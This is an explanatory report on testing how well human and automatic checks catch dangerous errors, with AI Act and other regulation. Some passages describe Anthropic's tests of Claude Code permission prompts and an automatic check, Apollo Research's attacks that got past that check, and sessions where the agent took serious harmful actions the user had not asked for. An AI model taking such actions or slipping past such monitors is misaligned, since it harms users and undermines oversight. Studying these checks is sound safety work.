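In ordinary work, nobody knows how many of a machine's dangerous errors a reviewer has missed. A few come to light after an accident, but many never do. The catch rate is the share of dangerous errors that the human check stops. To measure it, a tester has to plant known errors, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many the reviewer stops.

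### How to run a seeded-error test

The tester starts with a list of errors that would do serious harm, drawn from past incidents and an analysis of how the machine can fail. The list should include cases where the machine gives no warning, because reviewers miss those too. For example, a robotaxi company could send its remote agents a recorded scene of a school bus with its stop arms out, presented as a question from a live car, and no vehicle would move if an agent answered "No".

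The tester then mixes the seeded errors with ordinary cases. Because of the prevalence effect, a test in which half the cases are dangerous gives too high a catch rate. But a test with a realistic error rate can take too long. If a reviewer handles 200 cases a day and one in 10,000 contains a seeded error, it takes 5,000 working days to collect 100 results. At one in 100, it takes 50 days. Most testers therefore have to seed errors more often than they really occur, and should treat the measured catch rate as optimistic.

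Reviewers should know about the test but not which cases belong to it. The software has to hold back any seeded error that a reviewer approves, and tell the reviewer afterwards, so that nobody acts on a made-up case.

For every case, the tester records the reviewer's decision and the time it took. Catches that come too late count as misses. If a reviewer flags 90 of 100 seeded errors but flags 15 of them too late, the catch rate is 75%. The tester also needs to know how many harmless cases the reviewer rejected, since a reviewer could stop every dangerous action by rejecting everything.

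### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the FAA was introducing threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Its principles predate airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace them to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who monitor radar or inspect factory goods.

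Airports typically add an image of a threat to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was one of these added images. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether these results predict how well screeners find real objects. They analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also did better in the covert tests. For a screener one standard deviation above average, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher.

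Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the projected ones. Projection is therefore better for comparing screeners or tracking changes over time than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

One reason for the gap is that many projections look fake, and a screener can learn to spot their flaws without getting better at spotting bombs. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) reported that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a bomb that seemed to float at an angle above neatly packed belongings. The share was 8% for threats projected into a bag and 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray.

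Screeners may also come to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of them each year, yet the share that screeners found kept rising. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity. They recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average share found approaches 90%. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended a large library of threats that resemble the items screeners have to find.

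Judging an individual takes more data than judging a team. In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 projections per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when most screeners scored so highly that they were hard to tell apart. By then, four in five screeners had seen too few projections for their scores to be that reliable.

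Projection tests only how well screeners read the image. Covert tests can also cover searches of the bag and the person, so Buser and colleagues recommend keeping both. They also warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may relax when the system indicates that an image contains no projection, even though a suspicious object in it might be real.

### Separating ability from caution

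One reviewer may catch more errors than another because they are better at recognising errors or because they are more willing to reject doubtful cases. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates ability from caution. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of danger, and that the strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless cases and one for dangerous cases. The distance between the curves measures the reviewer's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, while a more cautious reviewer is one who rejects cases on a weaker impression of danger.

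If *H* is the share of seeded errors the reviewer stops and *F* is the share of harmless cases the reviewer wrongly rejects, then

ability: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

reluctance to reject: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(20%) is −0.84. A reviewer who guesses has a *d*′ of 0. A positive *c* means the reviewer tends to approve when in doubt.

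Suppose Ana and Ben each review 100 seeded errors among several thousand harmless cases.

| Reviewer | Seeded errors stopped | Harmless cases rejected | Ability (*d*′) | Reluctance to reject (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |

Ben distinguishes good cases from bad at least as well as Ana does. With 100 seeded errors each, the difference in their ability could easily be due to chance, but the difference in their reluctance to reject cases is far too large for that. Ben would stop about 83% of the errors and wrongly reject 17% of the harmless cases if he rejected cases as readily as Ana. He may need permission to cause delays more than the training in spotting errors that a manager would order after seeing only the catch rates.

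In 10,000 cases with 10 dangerous errors, Ana stops two more of the errors than Ben but rejects about 1,500 more harmless cases. As with an alarm threshold, which habit is better depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a wrongly rejected case.

You therefore can't tell from a low catch rate alone what is wrong. Anthropic found that testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their permission prompts, but did not publish how often the testers refused harmless ones. If they refused 3%, the rate for Claude Code's ordinary users, their *d*′ was about 0.8, and they could hardly tell the commands apart. If they refused 0.1%, it was about 2.0, similar to Ben's, and their problem was mainly that they were too inclined to approve. Better explanations would suit the first problem, and a safer default answer the second.

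Airports often don't know how many bags their screeners wrongly reject. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which did hold too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. Some airports instead show screeners prepared images of entire bags, including harmless ones, and can therefore count wrongful rejections directly.

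### What approval rates, logs and self-reports leave out

Companies often measure oversight with figures their software already collects. The most common is the approval rate, which is almost useless for estimating the catch rate. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. If one rejects only the 10 dangerous requests and the other rejects only 10 harmless ones, both have an approval rate of 99%, but their catch rates are 100% and 0%.

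A log can show that someone opened a case for 40 seconds and clicked "Approve", but not whether they read it. Logs are more useful for proving that a check did not happen, such as when someone approves a ten-page report two seconds after opening it. A list of the errors that reviewers caught leaves out the ones they missed. If they stopped 30 errors last year, the list can't show whether there were 31 in total or 300.

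Records of actual harm are better evidence than tests with planted commands, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. But users chose which mode to work in, so those who kept the prompts may have been doing different work. The sample also left out any harm that the safety systems did not flag.

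People's own accounts are the weakest evidence of how well they did. In its guidance on testing medical devices, the US regulator, the FDA, notes that a user may make several errors without knowing it and have no complaints afterwards. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to watch people use the device as well as interview them. An interview can explain why someone pressed the wrong button, and can reveal confusion that caused no error during the test.

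### How many people a test needs

If all 20 people in a test succeed, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at least 85% of all users would succeed, but not that everyone would. If only 85% of users could do the task, all 20 would succeed 3.9% of the time (0.85 to the twentieth power), which is less than 5%.

In general, if nobody fails, the number of participants needed to claim a success rate of *p* with 95% confidence is

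*n* = log(0.05) / log(*p*), rounded up.

| Success rate to be claimed | Participants needed if nobody fails | Participants needed if one fails | Chance that nobody fails if the true rate is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 83% |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 5% |

Testers usually use 20 for the 85% claim, one more than the minimum. After *n* successes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

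The last column shows why companies dislike these tests. A check that works for 99% of people will fail a test with 59 participants nearly half the time, because one failure is enough. Showing that a check works 99.9% of the time takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Chemical plants give an operator's response to an alarm only a tenfold credit for reducing risk, but even that assumes 90% success, which takes 29 such trials to show.

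The arithmetic applies only to independent trials. If ten people each do the task 30 times, the 300 results are not independent, because someone who has misunderstood the display may fail all 30 of their trials. Participants must also resemble the eventual users, and the claim applies only to the situation tested. A test in which twenty drivers cope with a stationary car on a dry road doesn't show that drivers would cope with a pedestrian in the rain.

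### Testing drivers

Car makers use this arithmetic under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. The standard uses the term "controllability" for a driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that engineers rate controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), and combine the rating with the severity of the harm and how often drivers meet the situation. For class C2, at least 90% of drivers must be able to avoid the harm, and for C1 at least 99%. A rating closer to C0 allows less demanding requirements for the electronics, so manufacturers have an incentive to find that drivers can avoid the harm.

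An industry code of practice accepts 20 drivers without a failure as evidence for C2. This is generous, since 20 drivers support a claim that 85% can control the situation, and a claim of 90% takes 29. For C1, the code describes a test with drivers as too much effort, and engineers commonly rely on expert judgement. A later code for automated driving, by EUCAR (2022), the car makers' research association, also allows companies to approve controllability based on driver tests, expert assessments or both. EUCAR also requires companies to check for misuse and fading skills after launch, which is useful because a single test drive can't reveal them.

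Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute tried the 20-driver rule on Tesla's Autopilot. Wiggerich, in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* (2023), describes how 20 people with no experience of such systems followed another car around a test track for about half an hour with Autopilot on. Another 19 drove the same Tesla by hand. At the end, the lead car swerved to reveal a stationary dummy vehicle about 15 metres ahead of it. Autopilot could not avoid the dummy without the driver's help.

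Three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit the dummy, and about half came within a second of hitting it. None of the 19 other drivers hit it or came that close. Autopilot therefore failed the test, which required all 20 drivers to avoid a collision. With 17 successes in 20, one can claim only that at least about 66% of such drivers would avoid a collision.

The difference in collisions between the two groups could be due to chance, as Wiggerich acknowledges, but the difference in how close the drivers came to the dummy was too large for that. The comparison with manual driving shows that the task itself was manageable. The participants were new to Autopilot and had an experimenter beside them, so the study can't show whether regular users, who may be more skilled or more complacent, would do better or worse.

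### Why medical device tests can be smaller

Tests of medical devices often have only 15 participants for each group of users, such as nurses or patients at home. Under the international standard IEC 62366 and the FDA's guidance, manufacturers use these tests to find and correct design faults before sale, not to prove a success rate. By the arithmetic above, if all 15 participants succeed, the result supports a claimed success rate of only 82%.

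Israelski's *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, a presentation from the medical device industry, gives the chance that a problem affecting a share *P* of users appears at least once among *n* participants as 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With 15 participants, the chance is 99% for a problem that affects a quarter of users, 79% for one that affects a tenth, and only 14% for one that affects 1%. A problem that rare could still kill many people if a million patients use the device.

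The FDA expects manufacturers to find the cause of every error and near miss on a task that could lead to serious harm. It does not accept a numerical target, such as 90% of new users setting an infusion pump correctly, as grounds for approving a device. According to Israelski, manufacturers had tried to use such targets to avoid explaining the failures they observed. A participant who almost gives ten times the right dose but notices in time counts as a success in the statistics, even though the near miss may have revealed the most important fault in the device.

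The guidance is also meant to keep tests from being too easy. Participants should get only the training that real users will get, and some time should pass between the training and the test, because people forget. In a test of a defibrillator that a bystander may use once in a lifetime, only each participant's first attempt counts.

A company that relies on a human check for an AI system needs both a large test with seeded errors, to measure how many errors people miss, and a small test with careful interviews, to learn why they miss them. The small test is cheap enough to repeat after each change.

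### What a second safeguard adds

Many systems have an automatic check as well as a human one. Their failure rates can be multiplied only if the errors that one check misses are no harder than average for the other to catch. In that case, two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous errors would together miss 1%. If the second check instead misses half of what the first one misses, 5% get through.

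To find out how often two checks catch the same errors, a tester has to plant identical errors for both and count the ones that both catch. Anthropic published the figures needed for this count for the 1,053 dangerous commands it planted in permission prompts.

| | People stopped it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
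| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automatic check alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. Adding people raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. People stopped 13.6% of all the commands, so if their failures had been independent of the machine's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the automatic check missed, but they stopped only 6. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments, although the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

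This is probably because some commands look harmless to both people and software. The testers were therefore least useful on the commands that the automatic check missed, where their help mattered most. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, people who performed like these testers would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one command that the automatic check had missed.

How much a safeguard adds depends on which other safeguards are already in place. Adding the automatic check to the human one cut missed commands from 910 to 110, while adding human reviewers to the automatic check cut them from 116 to 110. A company that quoted only the combined catch rate of nearly 90% could give the impression that its human reviewers accounted for a good part of it.

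These people saw every command, most of them harmless, and had no special information. Claude Code now uses people more selectively. According to Anthropic, it goes back to asking the user when the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A person who sees only disputed cases encounters dangerous ones more often and has more time for each. It would take another seeded test to show whether that raises the catch rate.

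Automatic checks need testing as much as human ones do. The safety company Apollo Research attacked one of Anthropic's automatic checks with synthetic examples. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks to help improve the check and kept others secret for a second round. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7% across both sets. The secret set is important because a developer can easily teach a check to recognise the examples in a test without making it better at catching other attacks.

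### Three people and one misunderstood screen

People can share blind spots with each other as well as with software. On 11 August 2020, Citibank, which handled the payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also mistakenly sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan.

The bank's software could make this payment only if staff entered a full repayment and diverted the principal to an internal account. To divert it, they had to fill in three fields, labelled "PRINCIPAL", "FRONT" and "FUND". A contractor filled in only the first. A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager approved it. All three people believed that one field was enough.

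The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. Some money was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning added no new information. Citibank found the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a court at first let them keep it. Citibank won on appeal in 2022.

Adding approvers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. If three people each miss 10 errors in 100 and their failures are independent, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 8 of each person's 10 misses are errors that everyone in the department would misunderstand, at least 80 in 1,000 get through, and a fourth or fifth approver from the department would miss those too.

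Citibank needed a check that used different information. Someone who knew only that $7.8 million was due could have compared that amount with the total about to leave the bank, without understanding the three fields. Software could have made the same comparison. Tests with seeded errors can show whether a second reviewer is worth having if the tester gives each reviewer the same errors separately and counts how many both miss.

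### Überlingen: settling in advance who prevails

A second safeguard can also contradict the first, as the controller and the collision-avoidance system did over Überlingen on 1 July 2002, so the person acting on them has to know which one to follow.

A Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo aircraft were flying at the same height on crossing courses. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. The controller could not see these instructions and repeated his order to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the systems issued their instructions.

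Either plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. The two machines had coordinated their advice so that one aircraft would climb and the other would descend. But the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their machine, so both aircraft descended. A human override can therefore be dangerous even when the person's plan is reasonable, because other people and machines may be following a different one.

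German investigators found that the international rules and the operators' instructions on this point were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the system as a backup to air traffic control. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict of instructions, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow the system even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

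The machine's instruction takes precedence here because the machine has more recent information about the two aircraft, coordinates both of them, and acts when only seconds remain. Where a machine can safely stop, a simpler rule is to let either the person or the machine stop it. A robotaxi whose own cameras detected a school bus's stop arms would then stay put even if a remote agent answered "No". Aircraft on a collision course can't stop, so one instruction has to take precedence, and crews and controllers have to practise with it before they need it.

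### When to redesign the check

A company should decide before a test what result would make it change the design, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards. For example, if the safety case assumes a catch rate of 90% and the tester plants 100 errors, the company should decide beforehand how many missed errors would lead to a design change.

| Errors missed | What the tester can conclude with 95% confidence |
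|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | The catch rate is above 90% |
| 5 to 15 | Neither |
| 16 or more | The catch rate is below 90% |

If the result falls in the middle, the company has not shown that the check does what the safety case assumes. It should collect more data and assume a lower catch rate in the meantime.

An acceptable average catch rate can hide a type of error that reviewers always miss. If reviewers catch 95 of 100 seeded errors, and the five they miss are the only ones with wrong units in a drug dose, the check offers no protection against wrong units. Late responses, a rise in wrongful rejections, and users switching off the prompts are also reasons to redesign the check. Each new version of the machine requires a new test, even if the last test went well, because the new version may make different errors.

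The next step is to find out why people missed the errors. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of human checks into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. More training would do little for a reviewer who has 10 seconds per case, which is a workflow problem, or for one who can't interpret the machine's output, which is an interface problem.

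Companies often promise training because it is cheaper than changing the product. When a test reveals serious errors, the FDA does not accept a promise of extra training or clearer instructions. The manufacturer has to show with new data that its change works. The same standard would suit other human checks, since a redesign can introduce new errors as well as remove old ones.

Somebody also has to look at results across many cases, because a reviewer who misses one error a month can't know that 50 colleagues are missing the same one. Gaube and colleagues call this wider review systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time.

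### When a machine should do the stopping

Some checks fail their tests however well people design them. The alternative is an interlock, which makes a dangerous action impossible until certain conditions hold, or an automatic stop, which halts the machine when a measurement crosses a limit. A microwave oven has an interlock that prevents it from running with the door open. The Therac-25 lacked the independent hardware interlocks that had protected patients on an earlier model.

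The case for replacing the person is clearest when there is too little time for a person to react, as in the last second before a crash, or when a simple measurement defines the danger and no judgement is needed, as with a tank that is 98% full. The case is weaker when the danger depends on something the machine can't measure, or when there are legitimate exceptions, as with the blocked warfarin prescriptions.

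A seeded-error test supplies the figures needed to choose between a human check and an automatic stop. Suppose a machine takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A person stops 6 of the 10 and wrongly halts 100 harmless actions. An automatic stop catches 9 and wrongly halts 200. The automatic stop therefore prevents 3 more dangerous actions but causes 100 more needless halts, so it is better if letting one dangerous action through does more harm than about 33 needless halts. That is almost certainly true in a chemical plant, though a needless emergency shutdown has its own dangers, but it may not be true in an office.

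A human check can be combined with an automatic safeguard. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map. The pilot flies until almost the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground, then the system pulls up automatically unless the pilot overrides it. It has saved more than ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. The pilot has nearly all the available time to act, and recovery is the default if the pilot does nothing.

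If the person remains as a backup to an automatic stop, they will have even less practice and even less reason to pay attention, as Bainbridge predicted. The company should then repeat the overlap test and use the new result as the measure of the person's contribution, which may be close to nothing. The automatic stop needs regular tests too. Plant operators close their valves on purpose at fixed intervals, because a valve that has not had to close for five years may have rusted open years ago.

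## What law and standards require, and who is held responsible

The main rules on human checks describe what a person must be able to do, and require the maker to build the machine so that the person can do it. They do not set a minimum share of errors that the person must catch, and most do not specify how to prove that the check works.

### What Article 14 requires of the machine

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (official European Commission text as of 27 July 2026) covers high-risk AI systems, including software used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products such as medical devices. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". A warning in the manual therefore does not meet this requirement if the screen makes oversight impossible.

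The article lists five things that people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The right-hand column gives examples of what each could mean for software that ranks job applicants.

| What overseers must be able to do | Possible design |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The screen states that the software was tested only on German CVs, and flags a sudden rise in rejections |
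| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter records a view of the applicant before the ranking appears |
| Interpret the output correctly | A score of 72 comes with a note that it is not a 72% chance of doing the job well |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button holds all rejection letters that have not gone out |

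Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some freedom in how much to build. The article sets no response time and no limit on cases per hour. It does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, so a robotaxi company's remote assistance would fall outside it.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system stays high-risk, and so remains subject to these duties, even if a person reviews what it does (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). But the Act does exempt some systems that pose no significant risk, including certain tools not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that a tool can influence people even if its maker didn't intend it to, and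 that providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies.

### Provider and deployer

The provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Under this division, neither company controls the whole check. If a provider designs a review to take 30 seconds and the deployer assigns each reviewer 200 cases an hour, the reviewer has 18 seconds per case. The provider cannot change the workload, and the deployer may be unable to change the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier note that Article 14 makes only the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace and depends partly on workload, accountability and training.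 They argue that Article 26 should be read to give deployers a similar duty for the causes they control. That reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

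The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer adds little if they can see that the first has already confirmed the match, or if both are looking at the same blurred image.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies if requiring two reviewers is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception may be practical when staff are short, but it removes the second reviewer where an error could do the most harm, since a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

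### When the duties apply

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, is dated 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

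| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many older systems may stay outside the Act for longer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act covers systems already in use before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Under the draft, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

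### The missing standard

The delay came partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has published that standard in its Official Journal. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management.

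The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of that draft, covers much of what Article 14 leaves out. It has sections on the time available to react, overload, cases where a person cannot intervene in real time, testing for automation bias, and keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent. DIN invited public comments until 7 October 2026.

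CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure that lets them skip the usual formal vote on delayed AI standards if the public enquiry is positive, and deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a weak requirement could remain in force until the revision. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, called for more openness in how these standards are developed in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Openness matters because a company that follows the standard will rarely have to justify its human check in any other way. Until the standard appears, providers have to rely on interim advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency.

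### Can anyone prove automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, and found no explanation in its drafting history for why it names no other. They expect the duty concerning awareness of this bias to be hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. They argue that displaying a notice about the bias is not enough, though a provider may claim that it is, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that if the bias occurs, this could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty.

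A court usually examines one decision, and one decision rarely shows a bias. In an experiment, ten British mammogram readers missed about 29% of a set of cancers without AI and 61% when the AI had failed to mark them, so roughly 29 of every 61 misses with the AI would have happened anyway. Even with such a strong effect, a patient could show only that the AI was slightly more likely than not to have caused a particular miss.

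A court also needs to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%. That figure indicates unfairness, but the overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio.

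They conclude that expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. An expert could examine reviewers' instructions, or timestamps showing that the reviewers approved cases too quickly to have read them. They also propose that the standards refer to the current state of research, so that the duty changes as the research does.

Tests with planted errors would answer part of their objection, because they cover many decisions and the tester already knows the right answers. They work for errors such as a missed cancer or a wrong payment, but less well for hiring or asylum decisions, where people disagree about the right answer. A requirement to test would also be more useful than one to raise awareness, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically still followed errors planted in its output.

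### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examined why human oversight falls short. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists twelve assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers wrong or too optimistic.

| Assumption | What can happen instead |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for | Road markings are missing or damaged |
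| It will hand over control in unusual situations | It doesn't recognise the situation, or has no way to ask |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The recommendation narrows the options a person considers |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person accepts whatever the system produces |
| Operators have the authority to decide | They fear the consequences if they overrule a system that proves right |
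| People and machines work better together | Each makes the other's weaknesses worse |
| Operators have suitable means of overriding the system | The controls are slow or unclear |
| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation makes a wrong answer convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a system's shortcomings | Subtle errors get through, and the company tests less |
| Operators know what to do | Nobody has told them when to intervene |
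| Operators are able to do it | They cannot take over suddenly in an emergency |
| Operators have the right intentions | Their employer rewards speed over accuracy |

Several of these failures begin with the employer, and in two cases an override button would have made little difference. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, targets for the number of debt notices discouraged staff from reviewing them properly.

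The EDPS also describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than a biased one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The list is a good guide to what an inspector should look for. It cannot show how common each failure is, because the EDPS chose its cases to illustrate the failures. The EDPS also states that the list is not a legal interpretation.

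The warning that supervised decisions can be automated in practice has support in law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still make an automated decision under data protection law.

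### American rules for medical software and weapons

In the United States, a law passed in 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

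The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains what such a review requires. The software or its labelling should describe in plain language the data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how the developer validated it. It should also point out missing or unusual information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions generally does not qualify for exemption from device regulation, because the professional has too little time for the review.

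The 2026 revision also relaxed the 2022 version's requirement that the software offer options rather than one specific recommendation. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This avoids showing poor alternatives, but it leaves the doctor with nothing to compare the recommendation with. The exemption also depends on whether a doctor can review the reasoning, but experiments with explanations suggest that many doctors who can review it will still miss a bad recommendation.

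The January 2023 version of the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. It is more specific about the interface, which must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

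The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended and, by default, to stop or ask for further human input if it can't. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review many types before development and again before use. These testing requirements are stronger than those in Article 14. But the directive is internal policy that the department can change by itself, and the department's deputy head can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The AI Act does not cover military systems.

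### Proposals for remote assistance

No comparable federal rule covers remote assistance for driverless cars. After the Senate inquiry, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he was working on a bill that would set standards for where remote agents work, their qualifications, network delay and what companies must report. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices.

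Reporting would probably help most, since outsiders still do not know how often agents step in. The other announced standards cover the agent and the connection, and would not change the question on the agent's screen. In Austin, an agent with an American driving licence and a perfect connection could still have misread the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

In the inquiry, all seven companies also said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from an agent, but Markey's office argued that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A regulator could test the companies' claim by requiring each one to send its software wrong answers in simulation and publish how often the software rejects them.

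### Do oversight rules protect people or excuse bad systems?

Ben Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the best-known case against oversight rules. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight that most of them require. People follow bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably correct an algorithm's unfairness, so a rule that relies on them gives a false sense of security. It also makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

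Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and give evidence that any human check it relies on is effective. The public or its representatives would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the system.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails when employers leave out the conditions it needs. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions, which the EDPS adopts: the overseer must have the power to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers lacked the freedom to act on their judgement, and the Robodebt staff worked under targets that undermined their intentions. Neither case shows what would have happened if all four conditions had been met.

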